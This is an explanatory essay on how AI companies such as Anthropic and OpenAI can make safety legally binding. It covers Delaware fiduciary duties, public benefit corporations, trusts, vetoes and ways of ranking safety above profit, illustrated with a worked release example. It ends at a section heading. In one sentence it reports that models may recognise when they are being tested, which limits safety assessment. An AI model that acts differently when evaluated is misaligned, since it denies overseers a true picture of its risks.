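# How AI companies can make safety a binding objective: duties, trusts, vetoes and enforcement

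## Background: whom an AI company's directors answer to

Several companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence raise money from investors while promising to put safety, or the benefit of humanity, ahead of profit. The best known are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Whether such a promise is legally binding depends mostly on company law, which determines who appoints the directors, what duties they owe, who can sue them, and how easily anyone can change the rules. For both companies, that is chiefly the law of Delaware, the US state where most large American companies incorporate.

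### How a corporation is run

Founders create a Delaware corporation by filing a charter, formally called a certificate of incorporation, with the state. The charter sets out the company's purpose and the kinds of stock it can issue, and it overrides the bylaws and any policy the company adopts later. Most charters permit any lawful business. A company that wants to commit itself to a narrower purpose has good reason to do so in its charter, because managers cannot change the charter on their own as they can a policy.

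Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts the business of every corporation under the direction of its board of directors. The board approves long-term plans and hires and fires the senior officers, most importantly the chief executive. The officers run the company from day to day. Some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to its law.

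Stockholders elect the directors, can remove them, and can sue them for breach of duty. By default nobody else holds those rights, as Anthropic pointed out when it announced its governance arrangements in 2023. Companies also often pay directors in stock, which ties the directors' wealth to the share price. Customers, employees and suppliers can bargain over terms, but a member of the public whom a dangerous product might harm has no contract with the company and no vote in it. Anthropic based its case for departing from the default on this gap, arguing that the more harm a company can do to people who never deal with it, the less those people can rely on the ordinary rules.

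A charter can also divide stock into classes with different rights. In the simplest company, every share carries one vote and an equal claim on profits. With separate classes, founders can sell claims on profits while keeping the votes, or give votes to someone with no claim on profits. Anthropic does both, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, lists five classes of common stock.

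| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board; no general vote | None |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven co-founders organized | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
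| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that someone who bought every Class A share on the market would own a large part of Anthropic's profits but still lose any general vote to the founders, 49.9% to 50.1%.

### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders, meaning legal duties to act carefully and loyally on their behalf. The duty of care requires them, before deciding, to read the material information, question what management tells them and take expert advice when needed. Delaware courts usually find a breach only where directors were grossly negligent, and even then the company's charter can free them from paying damages.

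The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and not to use their position for personal gain. They cannot have the company break the law for profit, and they must make a good-faith effort to see that it complies with regulations. A corporation's charter cannot exempt directors from damages for breaching this duty.

Courts apply these duties through the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors who made a decision were informed, honest and free of conflicts. According to Skadden's *Directors' Fiduciary Duties* (2020), a law firm's summary, a plaintiff can overturn the presumption only with evidence that the directors were at least grossly negligent in informing themselves, acted for interests other than those of the stockholders as a whole, or consciously disregarded a known duty. Without such evidence, the court will generally not ask whether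 the decision was wise. Kennedys' *Reinforcing the shield* (2026), another firm's review of recent Delaware cases, likewise finds that directors who honestly believed they were serving the company are generally safe from liability even if the result was bad.

Suppose an AI company has a finished model and test results that worry some of the staff. The directors spend two meetings on the results, hear from outside experts and delay the release by three months, reasoning that a serious accident would bring lawsuits, regulators and lost customers. A rival takes the market in the meantime, and a stockholder sues. The stockholder will almost certainly lose because the directors informed themselves and had nothing personal to gain, and the court will not consider whether three months was too long. If the board had instead released the model right after those meetings because the company needed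 the revenue, a stockholder who thought this reckless would face the same presumption in the directors' favor. Because the business judgment rule protects both decisions, it cannot by itself hold a company to a promise of caution.

Ordinary corporate law does favour profit in one respect, because directors must justify their decisions by the interests of the stockholders, however indirectly. A board can delay a model because an accident would ruin the company. But if it delays the model purely for humanity's sake and records in the minutes that stockholders will be worse off, a plaintiff can use those minutes as evidence that the board acted for other interests. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. A PBC's board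 can therefore safely give a wider range of reasons for its decisions, but it is not obliged to choose caution.

Lawyers also distinguish the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court uses to check whether they did it. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* defines the standard of review as what a plaintiff must plead and prove to win. The business judgment rule is a lenient standard of review, so a charter can require much more of directors than a court will enforce.

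### Where safety and investors' money pull apart

This matters mainly because AI companies depend on outside money. Frontier AI, the usual name for the most capable models of the day, needs very large amounts of computing power. Before its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI said one reason for the change was to raise the capital its mission required. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that its filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases of computing power and infrastructure.

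How much this pressure affects Anthropic is debatable. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) describes the company as unprofitable, with $6.2 billion of debt and a great need for cash. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* points out that it still held about $131 billion of the money it had raised, and that $72 billion of the $80 billion loss it reported for the first half of 2026 was an accounting charge caused by a rise in the company's own value. Mowshowitz reads the accounts more carefully, and by that reading Anthropic is in no immediate danger. But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and the company must pay for much of that computing power even if it goes unused. Only fast sales growth can cover bills of that size, and sales depend on releasing models.

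Investors can also take a safety commitment into account when they value a company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount the stock. Once a company's shares trade daily, such a discount shows immediately in the share price, which affects staff who own shares.

In 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. OpenAI acknowledged that this put it at a competitive disadvantage, and said it had made the choice without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The case illustrates the conflict, because the company that stops bears the whole loss while its rivals can carry on, and the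 benefit goes largely to people who own no shares in it. The board of an ordinary corporation could have ordered or refused the pause, and the business judgment rule would have protected either decision.

A delay does not always mean that a company put safety first. Anthropic postponed the early training of new advanced models by six weeks and told reporters that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

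### OpenAI, Anthropic and the others in late 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a PBC named OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the PBC's directors, can replace them at any time, and held 26% of the equity when the restructuring closed, compared with about 27% for Microsoft. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees safety across both bodies. The company is still private, but its president, Greg Brockman, expects it to be ready to sell shares to the public in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

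Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with no nonprofit parent, and its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. Under its charter, the company's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains in the long run. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. A single share held by the co-founders carries most of the votes on other matters.

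Google, Meta and SpaceX also develop frontier models, but they are conventionally owned corporations, and no separate body appoints their directors to serve a mission.

### Five tests of a binding objective

Nearly every promise in this field has some legal basis, so "binding" needs a stricter meaning. An objective binds a company to the extent that the arrangement around it passes five tests.

1. The rule states an order of purposes. If directors need only weigh safety against returns, almost any result satisfies the duty once they have done the weighing. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that PBC status makes it lawful for directors to balance public interests against profit, and does not make them accountable to the public for how they do it.

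2. Someone independent applies it. People whose pay, shares or seats depend on the company's growth will tend to find that safety and growth agree. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by critics of the restructuring, objects on this ground that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's Trust, whom the OpenAI Foundation added in September 2026.

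3. Those whom the rule restrains cannot easily remove it. Lawyers call this entrenchment, and it has a price, since a rule that nobody can change preserves its authors' mistakes. Anthropic regarded its Trust as an experiment, so its original design let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders alter the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority grew as the Trust gained power.

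4. Someone can enforce it. This means a person or public body with standing, the legal right to bring the claim, and also with a reason to bring it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, write as the lawyers who designed the Trust, and they explain that the company itself and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the Trust's terms. Those are parties with money in the company. They would have every reason to sue trustees who neglected profit, and much less reason to sue trustees who neglected safety.

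5. Those who apply the rule get the information they need. A board learns about a model largely from the managers who want to release it. Morley and colleagues report that the trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, and that the company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. A right to ask is also worth little to people who do not know that there is something to ask about.

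The business judgment rule weakens the fourth test, because even a plaintiff with standing will seldom defeat an informed and disinterested board. The second test therefore matters more, since a body that can dismiss directors does not have to prove gross negligence first. The first test also matters more, because the rule does not protect directors who consciously disregard a duty they know they have. A board that chose profit under a duty to balance has usually not done that. But if the charter states that safety comes first, and the minutes show that the directors understood this and released the model anyway for the revenue, a plaintiff has grounds to argue that they consciously disregarded their duty.

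## Ways to write an order of purposes

An objective passes the first test only if the founding document specifies what happens when safety and profit conflict. Naming a purpose is not enough. Anthropic's prospectus uses the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), but a director could agree with that purpose and still not know how much revenue to give up for a safer model.

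Drafters can choose among five kinds of rule. A permission rule lets directors consider safety. A balancing rule makes them weigh it against profit. A strict priority rule puts safety first and lets profit decide only between equally safe options. A limit lets directors pursue profit as long as the risk stays below a ceiling. An exclusion bars them from considering profit for a certain class of decisions.

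### The five rules applied to one release

In this example, which uses invented figures, a company has a finished model. Releasing it now carries a 1% chance of a serious harm to people outside the company. Three more months of work on safeguards would cut the chance to 0.2% and cost the company $600 million in profit. That $600 million already allows for the lawsuits and lost customers the company would suffer after an accident, so the harm, H dollars, falls entirely on other people.

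R(a) is the profit the company expects from option a, and p(a) is the chance that the option leads to the harm. Directors give a dollar of harm to others a weight of w, compared with a dollar of profit.

| Rule | Formula | In words | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Maximise R(a) − w·p(a)·H, for any w ≥ 0 that the board chooses | Directors may give safety weight, or none | Either option |
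| Balancing | Maximise R(a) − w·p(a)·H, with w > 0 | Directors must give safety some weight | At w = 1, delay only if H exceeds $75 billion |
| Strict priority | Minimise p(a); among equals, maximise R(a) | Safety first, profit only as a tie-breaker | Delay, whatever it costs |
| Limit | Maximise R(a) subject to p(a) ≤ t | Profit, as long as the risk stays under the ceiling t | Delay, if t is 0.5% |
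| Exclusion | For decisions in class D, minimise p(a) and leave R(a) out | Profit is not an admissible reason | Delay, whatever it costs |

Delay removes 0.8 percentage points of risk, which is worth 0.008 × H, and this exceeds $600 million once H passes $75 billion. The company therefore releases if the harm would be $20 billion, because delay avoids an expected $160 million, and waits if it would be $200 billion, because delay avoids $1.6 billion. This assumes that directors count a dollar of harm to strangers the same as a dollar of profit. If they give it a weight of w instead, the break-even point is $75 billion divided by w, so a board that gives outsiders a tenth of the weight would wait only for harms above $750 billion.

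The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation sets no value for w, so a board can satisfy it with a very small w. A duty to balance therefore differs less from permission than the wording suggests. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021), Bebchuk and Tallarita cite their study with Kobi Kastiel, which compared laws that allow directors to consider people other than stockholders with laws that require it, and found no difference in what the directors chose. The study looked at takeovers, where directors bargain with a buyer, so it is only indirect evidence about the release of AI models, but it is the nearest test available.

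Under a limit, the company's choice depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.5%, the company must wait, and if it is 2%, the company may release at once and keep the $600 million. If it is 0.1%, neither option is allowed and the company has to find a safer one. Once the risk is below the ceiling, the company has no reason under the rule to reduce it further, even if a million dollars would cut it from 0.49% to almost nothing. A ceiling on each release also doesn't limit the total risk. Fifty releases at 0.5% each carry about a 22% chance of at least one serious harm, if the risks are independent.

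Strict priority and exclusion lead to the same decision here, but strict priority covers every decision the company makes, whereas exclusion covers only a specified class. Under strict priority, directors still consider profit to break ties. Within the class that exclusion covers, the board doesn't need to see a revenue forecast, so directors are somewhat less tempted to let it affect their judgment of the risk.

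### Which decisions count as safety decisions

Exclusion works only if someone first decides that a decision belongs to the class. OpenAI's mission-only rule, for instance, covers safety and security issues. Latsonas (2026) explains in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that directors balance the mission against stockholders' interests on other issues. Managers usually write the board's agenda, and they can present the same launch date as a safety question or a marketing question.

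Many decisions that affect safety also look like ordinary financial decisions. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. Anthropic also disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. Such budgets determine which safeguards exist when a finished model reaches the board, and by then the board may be able to do little except delay.

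One remedy is to define safety decisions by their effect, so that any decision that materially changes the risk counts. But almost every decision does. Even a long contract for computing power would count, since only new releases can pay for it, and a rule meant for a few decisions would end up governing the whole business. Another remedy is a fixed list, such as the release of a new frontier model, the removal of a safeguard and the yearly safety budget. A list is predictable, which also lets managers plan around it, for example by shipping a new model as an update to an old one. Drafters can instead let a body other than management decide what counts. The most workable version is probably a list together with a power for an independent committee to call in any decision the list misses.

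### Strict priority read literally

Nearly every release carries more risk than keeping the model in the laboratory. If the board in the example could also choose never to release the model, strict priority would require that choice. Applying the rule to every model would leave the company with no products and, before long, no money for safety research. No board would follow such a rule, and directors who get used to ignoring it in absurd cases may also ignore it in reasonable ones.

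An alternative to ranking safety above everything is to rank the mission above profit. OpenAI's former operating company was a limited liability company, whose owners write most of the duties into a contract. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from a former OpenAI employee, a law professor and several advocates, quotes that contract. The company existed to ensure that safe artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is developed and benefits all of humanity, and its duty to that mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". This wording lets a board release a model that carries some risk, because withholding a useful model also deprives humanity of its benefits. Directors must then balance safety against benefit with no fixed weights, though profit still ranks below the mission.

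A drafter can also add a tolerance and treat options as equally safe if their risks differ by less than, say, 0.1 percentage points. The 0.8-point gap in the example far exceeds this, so the company must still wait. After those three months, if waiting another three would cut the risk only from 0.2% to 0.15%, the company may release. Increases within the tolerance can add up, since ten steps of 0.09 points each come to 0.9 points. The drafter can prevent this by measuring every step against a fixed baseline instead of the previous step.

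### Risk estimates that managers can shade

Every rule except permission depends on an estimate of p(a), and the people who produce the estimate often want the release. If they put the risk of releasing now at 0.4% instead of 1%, the release falls within the 0.5% limit, and the break-even harm under equal balancing rises from $75 billion to $300 billion. Strict priority and exclusion still require delay, because they depend only on which option is safer, and 0.4% is still more than the 0.2% risk after delay. To get round them, managers would have to persuade the board that three months of extra work would not make the release safer, which is harder to argue.

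An estimate can drift without anyone lying. If an honest range runs from 0.1% to 3%, someone has to choose which figure goes to the board. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that models may be aware of its tests, which significantly limits its ability to assess their safety, and that unexpected abilities may go unnoticed until after release. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough.

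The ceiling can also change. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's current safety policy, notes that Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. It still predicts that the policy will have some influence, chiefly through regular risk reports and a requirement that senior officers, the board and the Trust sign off on large increases in capability. A ceiling written into the charter would be harder to change, but the charter is a poor place for a number that scientists revise every year.

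The usual replies are that the board can take the estimate from people whose pay does not depend on the release, and record it before anyone presents the revenue forecast. It can also use the upper end of the range, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. In the example, an upper end of 3% would exceed every ceiling considered here, so using the upper end comes close to the literal strict priority that no company would accept.

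### The argument for staying at the frontier

The hardest objection to a ranking comes from companies that say they already put safety first and that revenue serves it. Anthropic set out its strategy in *Core Views on AI Safety*, and Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described it in 2023. Anthropic argues that leading on safety takes more than theory and papers, so it has to build advanced models itself. On this argument, rivals will build powerful models anyway, some perhaps with less care, and only a company with comparable models can study the dangers at first hand and set an example. Investors pay for such models and expect revenue in return. Latsonas reports the same reasoning at OpenAI, that capital makes the mission possible. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that Anthropic presented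 even its share offering as a step toward reducing the risks of AI.

This argument is serious, and it can leave a ranking with no practical effect. Let q be the chance that a rival causes the same harm, and suppose managers believe that a three-month delay would weaken the company's influence and raise q by one percentage point. The delay would then add 1 point of risk from the rival and remove only 0.8 points of the company's own, so strict priority for safety would favour release. The same is true for any rise in q above 0.8 points. Nobody can measure such a change, so a board under the strictest possible rule could defend almost any profitable decision as the safe one.

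OpenAI is an example of how much this reasoning can change an organisation. Latsonas quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying in 2017 that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders. Two years later OpenAI opened a for-profit arm because it needed billions of dollars. Anthropic's position in 2026 is a similar example. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company will host outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. On the same reading, it expects to lose to its rivals unless AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

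Critics can dispute the premise. A company slightly behind the leaders might still have models good enough to study, and a company that pushes ahead gives its rivals a reason to hurry, in which case delay would lower q. They can also question whether the loss is large enough to matter. The $600 million in the example is less than half of 1% of Anthropic's reserves, so the company would struggle to show that losing it threatens its place at the frontier.

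A rule can also state that the company's own competitive position is not a safety reason. Without that sentence, even directors under an exclusion rule, who may not consider stockholders' returns, can still consider revenue as a means to the mission. But the sentence would sometimes forbid a release that would have made the world safer. A limit on the risk of the company's own release is less open than the other rules to the argument that competitive position is a safety reason, because p(a) does not depend on what rivals might do.

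### Whether directors with several purposes answer to anyone

Lawyers and economists have argued for most of a century about whether corporations should serve more than one purpose. In the early 1930s the legal scholar Merrick Dodd proposed that corporations have a social function as well as a profit-making one. Berle (1932) agreed with this as economic and social theory but rejected it as a guide for lawyers. He argued that if managers no longer owed their duty to stockholders, and nobody else could hold them to account, their power would become absolute and they would use it to enforce their own claims. He would not give up the rule that managers must pursue profit for stockholders until someone offered "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". He also accepted that the law might one day put the claims of workers, customers and the community ahead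 of the stockholders'.

The economist Jensen (2002) argued in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* that managers should have a single goal, to maximise the long-run value of the firm. They should treat employees, customers and others well, but when interests conflict they should choose whatever maximises that value. A manager with two goals and no rule for trading one against the other can defend any decision by citing whichever goal it served.

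Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that supporters of plural purposes leave directors to decide which groups count, including whether people in distant countries or future customers do, and how to weigh one group against another. In their view, directors become less accountable to stockholders without becoming accountable to the other groups, which get neither a vote nor a right to sue. They add that directors' and executives' incentives stay the same. The Business Roundtable, a business association, has publicly promised to serve everyone affected by its members' companies. At 20 large companies whose chief executives sat on its board, an average of 91% of the chief executive's 2018 pay depended on performance, mostly measured financially. Greg Curtis, who heads the nonprofit that holds shares in Patagonia, a clothing company and public benefit corporation, shares the concern about accountability.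 He told Latsonas that boards can escape real scrutiny by invoking several competing aims.

*Shareholderism versus Stakeholderism* (Mayer, 2020) replies to a draft of Bebchuk and Tallarita's article. Mayer argues that serving stockholders already takes judgement, because they differ in how much risk they will take and how long they will wait for a return, and they care about their health and their descendants as well as their wealth. He adds that a pure profit rule has results few people would defend, since a board would have to reject a policy with enormous benefits for others if the alternative earned stockholders one dollar more. He also notes that the evidence about incentives comes from a system built for stockholders and does not show that another system would fail. *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020), a memorandum in the archive of the corporate lawyer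 Martin Lipton, argues that the law already authorises directors to serve wider interests and that business and politics require it.

Mayer's most useful point for AI companies is that directors should measure harms in their own terms and not convert everything into money. On this view, managers are also more accountable when a company states its purposes explicitly and measures them than when they have a vague duty to long-term value. Balancing in the example required a dollar figure for H, which is close to meaningless if the harm could be the deaths of millions, while a limit requires only the probability of the harm.

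Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that they never objected to hard judgements as such. They argue that the outcome depends on directors' discretion even under a mandatory duty, because Mayer and other supporters would keep the business judgment rule. This objection seems right against permission and open-ended balancing, but it is much weaker against a ranking that an independent body can enforce, which is roughly what Berle asked for. Mayer's explicit, measured purposes also look more like a limit than a balance.

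Choosing good directors does not make up for failing to rank a company's purposes. Not For Private Gain argued that directors of a public benefit corporation would owe the same balancing duty whether OpenAI's nonprofit or investors elected them. The nonprofit could dismiss directors who preferred profit, but their replacements would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice. The letter therefore asked that the certificate of incorporation give directors a primary duty to the mission.

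### Reviewing a ranking and reviewing a balance

Suppose the company in the example released at once, H was $20 billion, and an outsider wants to know whether the directors did their duty. Under a balancing duty, the release was correct for any weight on outsiders below 3.75, so the outsider would have to show that the law required a higher weight. Latsonas notes that Delaware courts have not yet defined what the balance requires. It is also hard to show that the directors never tried to balance the interests, because they know far more about the decision than outsiders do. Judges could weigh the interests themselves, but that would make them the decision-makers, and Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt that anyone would support it.

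Under strict priority, the reviewer asks which option the directors believed was safer and whether they chose it, and the board's minutes will often show both. Under a limit, the reviewer compares the estimate the board received with the ceiling. Neither task requires a judge to put a dollar value on a catastrophe. The parties can still dispute whether the estimate was honest and whether the decision belonged to the protected class, but those are largely questions of fact, which courts routinely settle with documents and expert witnesses.

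The advantage shrinks when the top purpose is vague. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation, declares a primary fiduciary duty to humanity. Latsonas doubts that a duty so broad can constrain anyone. A board can present either option in the example as serving humanity, but it cannot easily present a 1% risk as one below 0.5%.

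## Ranking duties in Delaware corporations, public benefit corporations and LLCs

Even a precise ranking binds directors only as far as company law gives effect to it. An AI company organising in Delaware can realistically choose to be an ordinary corporation, a public benefit corporation (PBC) or a limited liability company (LLC). Each form has a default duty that applies unless the founding document changes it, and some forms allow much more change than others.

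### Ordinary corporations and stockholder primacy

Directors of an ordinary corporation must serve the stockholders. Lawyers call this stockholder primacy and often illustrate it with *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, a Michigan case. In 1916 Henry Ford, who controlled the Ford Motor Company, stopped its special dividends to build a bigger factory and sell cheaper cars. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) quotes his stated ambition "to employ still more men" and to spread the benefits of industry as widely as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. Ford's openness about his motives contributed greatly to the dividend ruling. The court refused to stop the factory, however, because judges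 are not business experts.

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about the state's companies, took a similar view in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). eBay owned about 28% of craigslist, a classified-ads site whose two controlling stockholders charged for few listings and ran it largely as a community service. After eBay launched a competing site, the two adopted a defensive plan that would have diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares. They said the plan protected craigslist's culture. The court struck it down, holding that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders and cannot defend a policy whose admitted aim is to avoid maximising that value. The court did not require craigslist to charge for more listings.

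In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook (2026), a judge of the same court, restated the modern rule in July 2026. Directors of a traditional corporation must seek to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and they may consider other groups "only instrumentally to advance that end". Cook also cites *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), in which a Meta stockholder argued that directors should consider the damage their company does to the rest of the economy, because most investors own shares across the whole market and lose money from it. The court disagreed and held that directors must pursue the value of their own firm. An AI company's board would therefore struggle to defend a costly safeguard on the ground that its stockholders also own shares in the banks and hospitals that an accident would harm.

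The business judgment rule still gives a board wide discretion in day-to-day decisions. Henry Ford and craigslist's owners ran into trouble in court mainly because they said openly that stockholders came second.

The rule is much stricter when control of the company is for sale. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), Revlon's directors favoured one bidder partly because it had promised to support the price of notes held by Revlon's lenders. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once a sale was inevitable, the directors had to get the best price for the stockholders and could not bargain for anyone else. Courts review such sales under enhanced scrutiny, asking whether the directors' aim and the steps they took towards it were reasonable.

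A sale can end a safety policy that an ordinary corporation has kept voluntarily for years. Suppose one bidder offers $100 billion for an AI company and promises to keep its safety team, while another offers $101 billion and plans to dissolve the team. The directors have to take the second offer unless they can show that the first is worth more to stockholders. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware whom Cook quotes, wrote in 2014 that a board in this position cannot consider which bidder would be the more responsible steward.

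### What an ordinary charter can add

Founders can change some of these defaults in the charter. Section 102(b)(1) of the corporation statute, quoted in Not For Private Gain's May 2025 letter, allows any charter provision for managing the business or for defining and limiting the powers of the company and its directors, unless it is contrary to Delaware law. Section 141(a) puts the board in charge but allows exceptions in the charter, so a charter can give some of the board's powers to someone else.

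A drafter could therefore write a limit into an ordinary charter, such as a rule that the company has no power to release a model with an estimated risk above 0.5%. Directors would treat the limit much as they treat a law, and pursue profit within it. A drafter could also use section 141(a) to give an independent committee a veto over releases. But people who take over a board's powers under that section also take over the duties that go with them, so the committee might owe loyalty to the same stockholders the founders wanted it to resist.

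A clause in an ordinary corporation's charter that tells directors to put humanity ahead of the stockholders is less legally secure. A stockholder could argue that loyalty to stockholders is part of Delaware law, so section 102(b)(1) does not let a charter override it, and that the statute does not even let a charter excuse directors from damages for disloyalty. The company could reply that its investors bought their shares knowing about the clause. It could also cite section 368, under which the rules for PBCs do not affect the law for other corporations, to argue that a court should not infer from the existence of the PBC that ordinary corporations lack this power. The stockholder's argument looks stronger, and a company has little reason to take the risk when it can become a PBC.

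### The balancing duty of a PBC

The rules for PBCs are in the part of the Delaware Code titled *Public Benefit Corporations*, which the legislature first enacted in 2013. Under section 362, a PBC must be intended to produce a public benefit and to operate responsibly and sustainably, and its charter must name at least one such benefit. A public benefit is any positive effect, or any reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders, so making AI less dangerous easily qualifies.

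Section 365(a) requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the public benefit named in its charter against the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects. At a company like Anthropic, safety can enter this balance both as part of the public benefit and as an interest of the people whom a dangerous model might harm. But section 365(a) doesn't weight or rank the three interests, so safety doesn't prevail just because it falls under two of them. A charter can try to rank them, and OpenAI's has done so for safety and security decisions since 2025, as Not For Private Gain (2026) describes.

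Under Section 365(b), a director's balancing decision meets the duties owed to stockholders and the corporation if the director was well informed and had no conflict of interest, unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty under the same provision to anyone based on that person's interest in the public benefit or in the effects of the company's conduct. Someone injured by a model may be able to sue under ordinary injury law, but cannot claim under the PBC rules that the directors gave the injury too little weight.

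Section 365(c) protects directors further. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, so a director with a large personal stake in a fast release can still count as disinterested. If directors have no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under two other sections, which let a company free its directors from damages and cover their legal costs. Directors who never considered the public benefit would then usually pay nothing. A company that wanted its directors to take the duty seriously could reverse the rule on bad faith and disloyalty with one sentence in its charter.

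In the previous section's release example, a three-month delay costs $600 million and cuts the risk of serious harm from 1% to 0.2%. Directors who study the evidence and have no conflict of interest pass the test whether they delay or release, because a sensible person could make either choice. The statute therefore allows directors to put safety first but does not require it. A stockholder cannot overturn the delay merely by showing that it lost money, and nobody can overturn the release merely by showing that it was the more dangerous choice.

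### The first court decision on the PBC duty

Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that no court had directly addressed what the directors of a Delaware PBC owe before July 2026. The first case concerned MPower, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower had to hold $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025 to meet the terms of its debts, and it could not raise the money from new investors. Two funds that had already lent it about $109 million offered a rescue loan in return for the right to convert their old loans into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. The conversion would raise the funds' stake from about 25% to about 85%. A committee of three independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for a better deal and approved this one. The holders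 of more than half the stock had asked for a vote and did not get one.

Some stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better price. The parties agreed that *Revlon* would have governed the deal in an ordinary corporation, because the deal handed over control. Cook held that the duty to get the best price cannot bind the directors of a PBC, because the statute requires them to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests. Cook left open whether courts should apply a special form of enhanced scrutiny and ask if a PBC board's balance was reasonable, since the committee passed the test in section 365(b), which ended the case.

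In the two-bidder example, the board of a PBC could therefore accept $100 billion from the buyer that will keep the safety team. This is probably the PBC form's largest practical advantage for a safety-minded board. The law firm Cooley's note *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) warns that directors are protected only if they inform themselves about all three interests and can show that they weighed them. It also advises companies to define the public benefit precisely, because directors can balance only the interests they have identified.

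The case is less encouraging for anyone who wants to hold directors to the public benefit. The stockholders had to allege facts showing that the committee failed the test. The wider duty made the directors harder to sue, because to call the committee uninformed the stockholders had to allege that it neglected all three interests, and they had complained only about the price. Cook rejected their late argument that the committee had not balanced the interests at all, because it was not in their complaint and they had not used their right to ask for the company's records. Cooley observes that MPower won because nobody had properly alleged a failure to balance, not because the record showed any balancing.

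Cook also read the last part of the test, about a decision that no sensible person would approve, as a question of waste. Waste is an old and very lenient standard in company law, which a decision fails only if the company received practically nothing for what it gave. Suppose the harm in the release example were worth $1 trillion, so that releasing now added $8 billion of expected harm to others and earned the company $600 million. Most people would call that a terrible decision, but the waste standard leaves out harm to outsiders and compares only what the company gave with the $600 million it got. A later court could read the statutory words more broadly, since MPower's case did not involve harm to the public. Simmerman and colleagues, one of whom helped to design Anthropic's Trust, conclude that an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose should have significant protection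 and flexibility.

### What a PBC must report

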